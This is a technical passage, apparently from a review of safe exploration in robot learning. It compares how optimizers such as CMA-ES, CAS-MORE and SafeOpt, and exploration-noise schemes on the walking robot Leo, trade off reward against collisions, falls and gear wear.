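| 1.01 | 75% | 2.01 | 0.58 | 25% |

A sample aimed at 1.00 m collides half the time and averages about 1.05, but when it does not collide it scores 2.00, which ranks above the safe aim's 1.98. If the optimizer runs each sample only once, that score looks the same as a real improvement. The 0.99 m aim is even more misleading, because it beats the safe aim in three comparisons out of four although its average is much lower.

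A larger batch is more likely to contain a lucky success. Of ten samples aimed at 1.01 m, at least one succeeds with probability $1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$. A successful sample scores 2.01, ranks above every safe one and gets a large weight in the next mean. Seven or eight of the ten typically collide, rank at the bottom and get no weight.

These errors all push the mean the same way, so they don't cancel out even over a large batch. Suppose CMA-ES keeps its spread fixed and ranks a very large batch with the same weights as in the noise-free example. With a spread of 10 mm, the mean settles at about 1.00 m, where half the samples collide. With a spread of 2 mm, it settles at about 1.01 m, where three quarters do. Without noise, one third collided at any spread. In a narrow batch, all the samples aim at nearly the same depth and have nearly the same risk of collision. Chance therefore determines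 which ones stay clear of the floor, and CMA-ES ranks those by depth, so the mean keeps moving down.

A learner that maximized expected fitness would aim at about 0.96 m with the wide spread and 0.976 m with the narrow one, and at most 0.2% of its samples would collide. CAS-MORE approximates this by fitting a surface to the scores, which averages out noise across neighbouring samples before the method compares depths. Near 1.00 m, about half the scores are close to 2 and half are 0.10, so an accurate fit there would be close to 1.05. Beyond a depth of 0.98 m, aiming a millimetre deeper adds 0.001 to the score of a sample that doesn't collide, but it raises the risk of a collision by 2.5 percentage points, which lowers the expected score by about 0.047.

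### Results in the noisy hole

With the dense reward, CMA-ES again moved quickly down the hole but soon produced a solution that hit the ground. The noise hardly affected CAS-MORE, MORE-LS and BBRL-TRPL, which still reached into the hole but stopped slightly further from the bottom than before. The other methods' results changed little because they never got close to the floor.

With the sparse reward, CAS-MORE had the best mean and the best samples, with MORE-LS and BBRL-TRPL slightly behind. CMA-ES consistently produced solutions that collided. An engineer who cared only about the final mean had a reason to prefer CMA-ES in the noise-free dense runs, but not in the noisy runs, where its mean movement also hit the floor.

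The 2022 preprint also covers the noisy task, but lets the mean move further than the 2024 experiment does. Hüttenrauch and Neumann tested the mean over 100 rollouts each time and plotted the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which shows more of the bad runs than an interquartile mean does. Both ranking-based methods, CMA-ES and XNES, quickly found a mean that performed well, then failed as the tip approached the ground, and their samples were very likely to collide. Hüttenrauch and Neumann attribute this to lucky rollouts, in which a sample reaches unusually deep because the hole happens to be deep, and so ranks high even if it performs poorly on average.

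### Table tennis

In the second task, a simulated seven-joint arm, the Barrett WAM, has to hit a forehand smash. The ball always starts from the same place, but its speed towards the robot varies. The learner sets 14 parameters, which all start at zero, so it has to discover the stroke from scratch. A stroke succeeds if the ball lands within 10 cm of the far edge of the table.

Hüttenrauch and Neumann found that CAS-MORE consistently put about 90% of balls in this target zone, while CMA-ES managed about 60%. This fits the luck explanation, because a stroke aimed at the very edge scores best when the ball happens to arrive at the right speed. But BBRL-TRPL, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, also reached only about 60%, so ranking cannot fully explain the gap. MORE-LS, which shares CAS-MORE's quadratic model, was among the best methods, so the model may matter as much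 as the absence of ranks.

The reward in this task favours risk more than the hole-reaching reward does. If the racket meets the ball squarely, a ball that lands in the last 5 cm of the table scores between 17.5 and 18, one that lands just short of that strip scores about 4.9, and one that misses the table scores at most 1.5. A stroke that lands the ball in that strip on only a quarter of attempts and otherwise misses the table can thus average about 5.5, more than a stroke that always lands it just short. CAS-MORE reached 90% because a more reliable stroke to the far edge was available and scored higher. Without one, maximizing expected fitness could have favoured a stroke that usually missed.

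The preprint also reports a success rate of roughly 60% for CMA-ES, but on an easier task. Hüttenrauch and Neumann counted any ball that landed on the opponent's side, and the arm already started with a forehand motion, though it missed the ball. By that standard, CAS-MORE returned nearly every ball, and XNES did about as well as CMA-ES.

### Beer pong and the jump onto a box

In beer pong, the same arm throws a ball that must bounce on the table and land in a cup. The ball is fixed to the last joint, so the learner controls only six joints, through 12 parameters. Noise changes the ball's velocity at release. In hole reaching and table tennis, the robot can allow for noise by aiming a little short. Hüttenrauch and Neumann designed the beer pong task so that no cautious strategy exists, and some throws miss the cup whatever the robot does.

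CAS-MORE gave the best balance of learning speed and final performance here. BBRL-PPO, the version of BBRL without update limits, came close to learning a good throw but then got worse, presumably because its updates were too large. The preprint reports that CMA-ES and XNES also found a good mean in this task, although their samples remained significantly worse than CAS-MORE's. They likely found a good mean because noise affects all reasonable throws in much the same way. A lucky throw is then little evidence of whether its aim was riskier than similar ones, and ranking errors tend to cancel out instead of moving the mean towards danger.

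The last task uses the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump onto a box. The box's distance and height vary, and the learner sets nine parameters. In a successful jump, the robot crouches deeply and then extends fully, which carries it well clear of the box's edge. Only CAS-MORE, MORE-LS and BBRL-TRPL solved the task. CMA-ES again improved quickly at first, then failed once the noise began to affect the robot's path.

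Hole reaching is the only one of the four tasks with a count of harmful events. A ball that misses the cup damages nothing, so the success rate in beer pong measures reliability, not safety. A Hopper that clips the box and falls could well damage itself, but the results include only its success rate, and a failed jump may be a harmless short hop or a hard fall.

### Clipping and the collision rate

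Without noise and with small batches, CAS-MORE could solve the hole task only with clipped scores. The larger batches in the preprint's noisy runs allowed a good fit without clipping, so Hüttenrauch and Neumann could compare results with and without it. Clipping sped up learning and produced a mean that reached deeper into the hole, but it slightly raised the collision rate and slightly lowered the average fitness of the samples. In table tennis, clipping gave slightly worse results, which they attributed to the weaker penalty for poor strokes.

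Clipping weakens the penalty when collisions are rare. If the clean reaches in a data set all score about the same and a fraction $p$ of the samples collide, a collision lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations below the average. This is beyond the cut-off of three whenever $p$ is under 10%, so after clipping, a collision counts as no worse than the shallowest successful attempt. Once 10% or more of the samples collide, collisions keep their full penalty. For a robot that breaks easily, rare collisions most need a heavy penalty.

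### Why maximizing expected fitness does not guarantee safety

Suppose one behaviour earns 10 nine times out of ten and breaks the robot otherwise, which the experimenter scores as −5. A second behaviour always earns 8. The first averages

$$0.9\times 10+0.1\times(-5)=8.5,$$

so a learner that maximizes expected fitness prefers it. The learner has made no mistake, since 8.5 is the higher average. But a batch of 64 such rollouts would break the robot about six times, and the chance of getting through the batch without a break is about 1 in 850.

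The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. If the risky behaviour breaks the robot with probability $p$, the safe one wins only when the score for a break is below

$$10-\frac{2}{p}.$$

For a 10% risk, that threshold is −10. It falls to −190 for a 1% risk and to −1,990 for a risk of one in a thousand. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance how rare an accident the penalty should rule out, because under any fixed penalty, taking a small enough risk still raises the expected reward. With CAS-MORE, penalties this large would probably also need clipping, which removes much of their effect.

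In the hole task, maximising expected fitness led to cautious behaviour because the penalty for a collision was hundreds of times larger than the reward for reaching a few millimetres deeper. A safety limit instead caps the probability of harm, $P(g>h)\le\delta$, where $g$ is the safety function, $h$ its threshold and $\delta$ the permitted risk, and extra fitness cannot compensate for exceeding it. CAS-MORE has no such limit, so the low collision rates measured in these tasks do not guarantee low rates under other tasks or rewards.

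### The case for ranking under noise

Other roboticists consider ranking well suited to noisy problems. In *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics*, Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017) introduced the Black-DROPS method and argued that "only the ranking of potential solutions matters" if the optimizer is designed for noise. Estimating each candidate's expected fitness accurately would then be wasted effort.

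Their version of CMA-ES moves its mean by averaging the better group of samples with equal weights. They argue that errors in rank therefore matter only for samples near the boundary between the better and worse groups. If noise puts a sample in the wrong group, the averaging dilutes the error. CMA-ES also tries many similar samples around its mean, which has much the same effect as running one sample many times. They call this implicit averaging.

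The experiments support the claim for the problems tested. Black-DROPS learns a statistical model of how the robot moves, using Gaussian processes, then runs CMA-ES inside that model. It scores each candidate on a single random rollout of the model. On a simulated pendulum, it found a working controller in all 120 runs. PILCO, a leading method that computes expected reward analytically, did so in 89% of runs. The two performed about equally on a harder balancing task. A physical arm with four joints learned to reach a target within five episodes of four seconds each.

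The hole task breaks two of the argument's assumptions. A sample aimed at 1.00 m ranks near the top or near the bottom depending on the floor, so it isn't a borderline case. The errors also don't average out, because a deeper aim ranks higher whenever it is lucky. In the Black-DROPS experiments, by contrast, rewards depended smoothly on the distance to a target, with no sudden drop for a collision, so neighbouring candidates had similar scores and probably similar noise. Bad candidates also could do no damage, because CMA-ES tried them inside the model and, after an initial random episode, the physical arm ran only the best controller from each search.

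Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues added to implicit averaging an earlier rule by Hansen and others, which reruns some randomly chosen candidates and counts how often their ranks change. If the ranks change too much, CMA-ES widens its search so that the differences between candidates stand out from the noise. In the simplified hole task, widening the spread from 2 to 10 mm would reduce collisions from three quarters to a half, and a much wider search would approach the noise-free figure of one third. On a physical arm, however, wider samples bring new hazards, and in this task the walls of the hole are only 10 cm to either side of its centre.

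Hüttenrauch and Neumann acknowledge that ranking-based methods need several runs of each sample when fitness is noisy, but they don't mention doing this for CMA-ES in their experiments. Their results therefore show that plain CMA-ES fails on these tasks, but not whether a version built for noise would also fail.

### Smaller steps

*CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (Nomura, Akimoto and Ono, 2024) handles noise without repeated runs by shrinking each update of the search distribution when noise dominates. If $\eta$ is the learning rate (the fraction of the proposed update that is applied) and $N$ the batch size, the random part of an update is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{N}$. Smaller steps therefore average the noise over many batches, with much the same effect as a larger batch. The method estimates the signal-to-noise ratio separately for the mean and the covariance, using recent updates,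 and adjusts each one's $\eta$ to keep it proportional to that ratio.

The tests used mathematical functions with ten parameters and added Gaussian noise with the same variance to every score. Under strong noise, CMA-ES with a small fixed learning rate stopped improving before it reached the optimum, while the version with an adaptive learning rate continued to improve. The experiments measured the true fitness of the search distribution's mean and included no robot or safety measure.

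Ranking works well when the noise is the same size everywhere, because the better of two samples then wins more than half of their comparisons, and making more comparisons helps. In the hole task, however, the 0.99 m aim beats the safe one three times out of four, so more comparisons only make the search approach the wrong depth more steadily. The calculation for a very large batch already removes nearly all the random error, yet half to three quarters of the samples still collide.

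The method also widens the search when noise lowers the learning rate for the mean. Nomura and colleagues do this because theory suggests that a smaller rate calls for a larger spread. If the rate halves, the standard deviation of the samples doubles. This is harmless when optimizing a mathematical function, but a robot would be trying its most scattered movements just when its measurements were least reliable.

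### Repeated runs and their cost in collisions

Running each sample several times and ranking the averages removes the error, because the averaging happens before the ranking. If the arm runs the 1.00 m sample four times, that sample outranks the safe aim only if all four rollouts are free of collisions, which happens 6% of the time rather than the 50% for a single run. But the four runs cause two collisions on average. For ten samples aimed at 1.01 m, running each four times lowers the chance that at least one has no collisions from 94% to about 4%, but raises the expected number of collisions from 7.5 to 30.

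Rare failures are much harder to expose. An aim of 0.981 m, which is 1 mm too deep, collides once in 40 rollouts. After four runs, there is a 90% chance that it has not collided and so still outranks the safe aim. The robot would have to run it 28 times before at least one collision became more likely than not. Repetition therefore corrects the ranking most easily for behaviours that fail often, and the robot has to go through those failures for each correction.

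Recent variants of CMA-ES choose the number of repeats automatically. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) splits the repeated runs into two halves, ranks the samples separately with each half and computes two proposed updates. If the updates differ too much, it increases the number of repeats. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) balances the expected improvement from an update against the number of runs it takes. It also bases its weights on differences in score rather than on rank alone. Neither rule, as described, includes a penalty for harm, so a run with a collision counts as one evaluation, like any other run.

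Racing allocates repeats to individual samples. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, combined it with CMA-ES as follows:

1. Run every sample once.
2. Run each undecided sample again and compute a confidence interval for its average fitness.
3. Accept a sample into the better group once its interval lies above those of enough others, and discard it once its interval lies below those of enough others.
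4. Stop when the better group is full or the race reaches its limit on runs per sample.

The limit starts at three runs. It grows by half after a race that ends undecided, up to a maximum of 50 in their experiments, and shrinks again after a decisive one. One version of the race uses Hoeffding's inequality, which says that after $t$ runs the measured average lies, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

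$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the true one, where $R$ is the range of possible scores.

On simulated tasks, racing made CMA-ES learn faster and depend less on its settings. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, both racing versions succeeded in more than 80% of trials with all nine settings tested, while ordinary CMA-ES did so with 18 of 32. On a swimming robot with four segments, however, CMA-ES with racing learned too slowly to succeed, presumably because the limit of 50 runs let each update use too many runs.

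Heidrich-Meisner and Igel point out that a few runs are enough to detect a really bad behaviour. For a robot, this is an advantage over a fixed number of repeats, because their method soon discards a movement that always crashes, though it takes longer to discard one that crashes only sometimes. In the simplified hole task, scores range from 0.10 to 2.02, and the averages for the 0.98 m and 1.00 m aims differ by 0.93. Separating them with Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence for each interval, takes about 32 runs of each aim, during which the arm would hit the floor about 16 times. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's method needs somewhat more runs because it corrects for making many comparisons.

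## Leo the walking robot: falls and worn gearboxes during learning

The two-legged robot Leo carried damage from each rollout into the next, unlike the simulated arms. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built it to learn to walk by trial and error. Schuitema reported in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (2012) that an early version walked for eight hours under a preprogrammed controller before it broke down, but lasted only five minutes when it was learning.

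### Five minutes of learning

A boom guides Leo around a circle of about 11 m and keeps it from falling sideways, and foam pads soften its other falls. The learner sets the voltages of both hip motors and the swinging leg's knee motor 30 times a second. Simple fixed rules control the remaining joints.

In Schuitema's simulations, a learner that started from scratch took about three hours to learn to walk on a level floor, and six hours when the simulation included control delay and the laboratory's uneven floor. Schuitema estimated that it would fall at least 5,000 times and judged the real robot would not survive. The real Leo therefore started under a preprogrammed controller. For a few minutes the learner estimated how good that controller's choices were, and then it continued learning by itself. Over 4.5 hours Leo walked about as well as it did under the preprogrammed controller. It also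 broke about every 30 minutes, usually in a hip gearbox, and repairs cost so much that Schuitema ran the experiment only once.

Schuitema attributes the rise from five minutes to 30 to better hardware, including elastic couplings between the motors and the joints. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, instead associates five minutes with learning from scratch and 30 with improving an existing gait. The hardware and the starting point probably both changed, so the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

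### How torque reversals wear out a gear

Meshing gear teeth have a small gap between them, called backlash, which in Leo's gearboxes is about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. While the motor pushes in one direction, the same tooth faces stay in contact. When the torque changes sign, the following happens:

1. The faces separate, and the motor accelerates freely across the gap.
2. The opposite faces meet, or "re-engage", while the motor is moving at speed.
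3. The motor's momentum adds to its torque and twists the elastic coupling until the coupling stops it.

Meijdam estimated the peak load by equating the work the motor does during this movement with the energy stored in the coupling:

$$T_{\max}=T+\sqrt{T^2+2\,T\,\theta\,k}.$$

Here $T$ is the motor's torque, $\theta$ the gap and $k$ the stiffness of the coupling. In Leo's hip coupling, a full torque of 2.5 newton metres produces a peak of about 5.9, and a third of that torque produces a peak of about 2.4.

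The last gear in each gearbox is aluminium and has 45 teeth. Each re-engagement uses up some of its fatigue life, which Meijdam adds up as

$$J=\sum_i\frac{1}{45\,N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of loads of that size that one tooth can survive. The gear should fail when $J$ reaches 1. Because $N_i$ falls roughly with the 3.8th power of the peak load, a re-engagement at full torque does about 30 times as much damage as one at a third of it. By this formula, the gear survives roughly 1,500 of the harder impacts or 45,000 of the softer ones.

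To test the idea, Meijdam attached a weighted pendulum to one of Leo's motors and set the motor to a new random voltage every 0.05 seconds. Three gearboxes failed after 3.4 hours on average. Meijdam then limited each voltage change to a third of the maximum voltage, which makes reversals rarer and gentler. Two gearboxes had not failed when he stopped those tests after 17 hours.

The bench test supports limiting voltage changes but makes it less likely that torque reversals were the main cause of the five-minute failures. It used a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than Leo's hip, so the gears should have failed sooner than on the robot, but they lasted much longer. Meijdam concluded that random motions explain little of why Leo's gears failed so quickly when it learned from scratch, and suggested that falls and footsteps might contribute more. His fatigue model predicted failure on the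 bench after about five minutes, roughly 40 times too early, so it is better suited to comparing methods than to predicting when a gear will break.

### Ways to choose the next voltage

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, used the fatigue model to compare ways of exploring. They simulated Leo with a realistic model of its motors, because experiments on the real robot would have kept damaging it. At each step, the learner chose one of seven voltages from −10.7 to 10.7 volts for each of the three motors. It used SARSA, which estimates the long-term reward of each choice in each state and corrects the estimate after every step.

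The comparison covers a learner without deliberate exploration and eight ways of adding it:

- Greedy always takes the choice with the highest estimated reward.
- ε-greedy does the same on 95% of steps and picks a completely random choice on the other 5%.
- PADA, which Meijdam devised, allows only the previous voltage and its two neighbours, 3.57 volts away on either side. It takes the best of these on 95% of steps and a random one otherwise. Going from full forward to full reverse therefore takes six steps, or 0.2 seconds.
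- PADA-2 also allows voltages two places away.
- OU adds noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each value stays close to the one before, to the best choice at every step.
- ε-OU adds this noise on only 5% of steps.
- ε-PADA chooses freely on ordinary steps and restricts only its random choices to neighbouring voltages.
- OU-PADA takes the best neighbouring voltage and then adds Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise.
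- AC-OU takes the best choice on 95% of steps. On the rest, it moves the previous voltage slightly towards zero and adds a random change.

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise $n_k$ at step $k$ follows

$$n_k=(1-\theta)\,n_{k-1}+\sigma g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is a fresh Gaussian random number and $\theta$ here stands for the rate at which old noise fades. The simulator multiplies $n_k$ by 10.7 to convert it to volts. With $\theta=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the noise changes by only about 0.2 volts per step but takes some 1,000 steps, or 33 seconds, to fade. If it runs long enough, its standard deviation reaches about 4.8 volts. The robot then walks with a large and nearly constant error in its voltages.

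### Falls, fatigue and return

The table gives averages over 50 runs with 95% confidence intervals. Fatigue is the total of $J$ over learning, which is roughly the number of gears worn out. The time before failure comes from the fatigue model and excludes damage from falls. The last column applies after learning, when the robot takes only the actions it rates best.

| Method | Return | Falls | Fatigue | Time before failure, start of learning (min) | Time before failure, after learning (min) |
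|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,908 ± 193 | 1,984 ± 241 | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 12.7 ± 8.9 |
| ε-greedy | 2,109 ± 122 | 3,529 ± 351 | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 11.7 ± 4.7 |
| PADA | 1,824 ± 180 | 5,099 ± 399 | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 339 ± 251 | 699 ± 357 |
| PADA-2 | 1,930 ± 150 | 2,962 ± 206 | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 73 ± 36 | 166 ± 57 |
| OU | 3,501 ± 110 | 15,919 ± 144 | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 5.2 ± 0.5 | 54 ± 27 |
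| ε-PADA | 2,193 ± 129 | 2,478 ± 294 | 55.5 ± 22.1 | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 18.5 ± 10.9 |
| ε-OU | 2,012 ± 154 | 2,098 ± 246 | 63.2 ± 30.8 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 15.8 ± 12.3 |
| OU-PADA | 2,811 ± 174 | 12,435 ± 227 | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 378 ± 296 | 1,292 ± 855 |
| AC-OU | 1,951 ± 176 | 2,348 ± 288 | 49.7 ± 21.7 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 21.1 ± 10.9 |

OU had the highest return and the most falls, about one every two seconds over more than eight hours. Anyone judging the methods by return alone would therefore choose OU despite its falls. The return was probably measured in test runs without noise, as in Meijdam's thesis, because a robot that fell so often could hardly have earned it while exploring.

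Under OU, Leo had to walk with time-correlated noise at every step. ε-OU applies the same noise on only 5% of steps, and Leo fell about 40% less often with it than with ε-greedy, so time correlation alone does not explain the falls under OU.

PADA cut fatigue to about a fortieth of ε-greedy's but led to 44% more falls. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot may need to reverse its motors quickly to catch itself, which PADA prevents. The results for PADA-2 support this explanation, since its wider choice of voltages reduced falls by 42% while fatigue rose only from 1.9 to 4.9. In Meijdam's earlier simulation of Leo, PADA did not clearly change the number of falls. He used it for only about the first two hours, but the predicted time before failure still rose from six minutes to nearly 11 hours, without a clear loss in final performance.

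The table contradicts the text of the 2017 paper in places. According to the text, choosing from actions near the previous one "dramatically reduces" the mean time before failure, but in the table PADA raised it from 4.4 to 339 minutes. The text also ranks OU-PADA just behind Greedy for fewest falls, but OU-PADA fell more than six times as often as Greedy. The text probably should have named ε-OU, which had the second-fewest falls.

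Koryakovskiy and colleagues also report in their abstract that a new method with time-correlated noise beat ε-greedy on all three measures: return, falls and fatigue. Their conclusion names ε-OU as this method, but its average return was slightly lower than ε-greedy's. ε-PADA had better averages than ε-greedy on all three measures, although only the reduction in falls is clearly larger than the uncertainty.

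Random exploration causes only part of the gear wear. Greedy, which makes no random choices, still wore out 69 gears. An untrained learner's estimates keep changing, so the voltage it rates highest can reverse from one step to the next even without added noise. At the start of learning, methods that restricted only exploratory steps had a predicted time to failure of 4.4 minutes. PADA, PADA-2 and OU-PADA, which also restrict non-exploratory steps, extended it to between 73 and 378 minutes. Even after learning, the behaviour learned with ε-greedy would have worn out a gear in about 12 minutes, so the final controller also needs a wear test.

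The 4.4 minutes may be close to the real robot's five only by coincidence, because the model predicted failure far too early on the bench and leaves out falls, which the real robot could not avoid.

### How many falls is a gear worth?

No method had both the fewest falls and the least fatigue, so the choice depends on the robot. Compared with ε-greedy, PADA leads to about 77 fewer gear replacements but about 1,570 more falls, so it does less damage if replacing a gear is worse than about 20 falls. PADA-2 causes fewer falls and less fatigue than ε-greedy, but its average return is about 8% lower. PADA is preferable to PADA-2 only if replacing a gear is as bad as about 700 falls.

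Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for robots like Leo, whose aluminium gears break easily. They recommend OU or OU-PADA where falls do little harm, and Greedy, ε-PADA, ε-OU or AC-OU where falls cause serious damage. A separate recovery controller could also reduce falls by taking over when the robot starts to topple.

These calculations treat all falls as equal and leave out the impact of each footstep. After learning with OU, Leo lifted its swinging leg higher than after ε-greedy and moved it faster just before the heel landed, at 0.87 metres per second rather than 0.66. The averages come from only five runs each and vary widely, but they suggest that the gait with the best return may also have the hardest footsteps.

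### Noise at each step and noise in the parameters

Leo's learner explores differently from CMA-ES and CAS-MORE, which draw one set of parameters and keep it for a whole rollout. If $\pi(s_t;x)$ is the action that a controller with parameters $x$ takes in state $s_t$, the two styles are

$$a_t=\pi(s_t;x)+\epsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t;x+\epsilon).$$

The noise $\epsilon_t$ on the left is new at every step, while $\epsilon$ on the right stays fixed throughout the rollout.

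Independent noise at each step strains gears by frequently reversing the torque. If the noise dominates the motor command and is as often positive as negative, the torque reverses on about half of all steps, or 15 times a second at Leo's control rate. Choosing the parameters of a smooth movement once per rollout causes far fewer reversals, but an unsafe choice affects the entire rollout, whereas successive errors from step noise partly cancel.

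Parameter noise also makes a sample repeatable, so an experimenter can rerun it or check it before the robot moves. Repeating a rollout with step noise would require replaying the whole sequence of random numbers, and even then the robot might respond differently.

Leo's results therefore can't be used to predict how many gears CMA-ES or CAS-MORE would wear out or how many falls they would cause. The results show that gear wear and falls can change in opposite directions without either change being visible in the return.

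### Smooth exploration on real robots

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) encountered the same problem in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* with a robot neck moved by four tendons. They first trained it with independent noise at each step, but had to stop early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons and would have broken them.

Their alternative, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), lies between step noise and parameter noise. It computes the noise from the robot's state with a randomly drawn function and keeps that function for several steps. Similar states then receive similar noise, so the command changes smoothly. Drawing a new function at every step gives ordinary step noise, and drawing one per rollout is close to parameter noise.

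In four simulated walking and running tasks, they measured jerkiness during training as

$$C=100\times\mathrm{average}\left[\left(\frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\right)^2\right],$$

which is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. Step noise scored between 3.6 and 5.1, and parameter noise between 1.8 and 2.9. But parameter noise lowered the return on three of the four tasks, most of all on the one-legged Hopper, where it fell from 2,434 to 1,685. With a new function every eight steps, gSDE scored between 2.4 and 4.1 and matched or exceeded the return of step noise on most tasks.

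The real neck then trained with gSDE for two hours. It followed a test path with average errors below 3 mm and 3 degrees, about as accurately as with an existing model-based controller. A controller trained with a filter on its commands was similarly accurate but nearly twice as jittery. Raffin and colleagues also used gSDE to train a four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours and a model car to drive round a track in under half an hour, both without simulation. The robots got through training, but the results include no count of falls, crashes or worn parts.

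Another approach makes the learned controller itself smoother. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training penalty for abrupt changes in action, which reduced oscillation on a physical robot. The penalty might also reduce the kind of wear that Greedy caused on Leo, but the controller was trained in simulation, so the test did not show whether the penalty protects a robot that is still exploring.

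More recent work changes how quickly the noise varies. White noise is independent at every step, while pink and especially red noise change more slowly. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) made the noise progressively smoother during training, following a pattern in babies' movements, and found that this could speed up learning. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compared 49 such schedules and gSDE in 6,000 training runs on a simulated arm and hand.

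Constant red noise cut jerk during training to 32% of white noise's level, with no significant loss in final performance. It also sped up learning on average, but the benefit varied by task, and several kinds of smoother noise slowed learning when the arm had to pick up and place a block. gSDE cut jerk to 44% of white noise's level but made learning slower than with white noise. López and Cruz drew a new gSDE function only once per episode. In Raffin and colleagues' tests, that setting also gave lower returns than drawing a new one every eight steps.

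Smoother noise also carries a robot further from where it started. When López and Cruz drove the untrained arm with noise alone for 50 steps, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 25 cm with white noise and 61 cm with the smoother red noise. They did not count collisions, but an obstacle half a metre away would usually be within the gripper's reach with red noise and out of reach with white noise.

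## Tuning a quadrotor with SafeOpt

SafeOpt tests a candidate only if a pessimistic prediction of its safety, based on earlier tests, meets a safety threshold. CMA-ES, CAS-MORE and the learners on Leo detected harmful behaviours only by running them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt and applied it to film recommendation and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) then used it to tune a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In 30 flights, SafeOpt found a faster, smoother controller, and no test fell below the safety threshold.

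SafeOpt picks one candidate at a time from a fixed grid of parameter settings, rather than drawing samples at random from a Gaussian search distribution.

### Predicting the safety of an untested setting

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which models an unknown function from a few tests and uses the model to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the function's values at different settings as correlated Gaussian variables, and a formula called the kernel determines how the correlation falls with distance. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the kernel

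$$k(x,x')=\kappa^2\left(1+\sqrt3\,r\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\ell},$$

where $\kappa$ is the expected size of the function's values and $\ell$ is the length scale. Two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.48, and two length scales apart 0.14.

After some tests with measured values $y$, the process predicts the value at a setting $x$, with a standard deviation:

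$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\mathsf T}(K+s^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\mathsf T}(K+s^2I)^{-1}k_x .$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between tested settings, $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and the tested settings, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ is small near settings the robot has tested often and rises toward $\kappa$ far from them.

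The original SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper bound on how fast the safety function $g$ can change:

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The Gaussian process gives a probable range for an untested setting. The Lipschitz constant gives a strict limit, provided that it is correct.

### One iteration

SafeOpt starts from at least one safe seed. If a setting is safe when $g(x)\le h$, an iteration runs as follows:

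1. Fit one Gaussian process to the fitness and another to each safety function, using all the tests so far.
2. Compute a pessimistic bound on safety, $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$. The confidence factor $\beta$ sets how cautious the bound is.
3. Extend the safe set. A new setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $u(x)+L\lVert x-x'\rVert\le h$.
4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might have the highest fitness, and those where a favourable measurement would make the safe set larger.
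5. Test whichever of these settings has the most uncertain value.

(Sui and colleagues require the safety function to stay above its threshold, which is the same rule with the signs reversed.)

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the predicted safety value at the seed is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\beta=2$, the pessimistic bound is 4. If the Lipschitz constant is 4, the robot may test any setting within

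$$\frac{5-4}{4}=0.25$$

of the seed. If the true constant is 8, however, a setting at that distance could have a safety value of $4+8\times0.25=6$, which is over the limit.

The plausible safety values at the seed range from 2 to 4, a width of 2. If a measurement confirmed the optimistic bound of 2, the permitted distance would grow to $(5-2)/4=0.75$, so another test of the seed might widen the safe set. If the most promising setting for improving fitness has a range of width 1.2, SafeOpt tests the seed again. Once the seed's range is narrower than 1.2, SafeOpt tests the promising setting instead. This comparison depends on the units of safety and fitness, so Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggest rescaling them if they differ greatly in size.

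### How measurement noise shrinks the safe set

Suppose the prediction of 3 comes from four tests of the seed, and the prior has little influence. If one measurement has a standard deviation of $s$, the average of four has a standard deviation of $s/2$, and the pessimistic bound is $3+s$.

| Noise in one measurement | Pessimistic bound | Distance the search may go | Tests of the seed needed to reach 0.25 |
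|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 9 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 16 |

With a noise of 2, the robot can only repeat the seed. Halving the permitted distance shrinks the safe region around the seed to a quarter of its size with two parameters, and to about 1/33,000 of its size with 15, as on the simulated arm.

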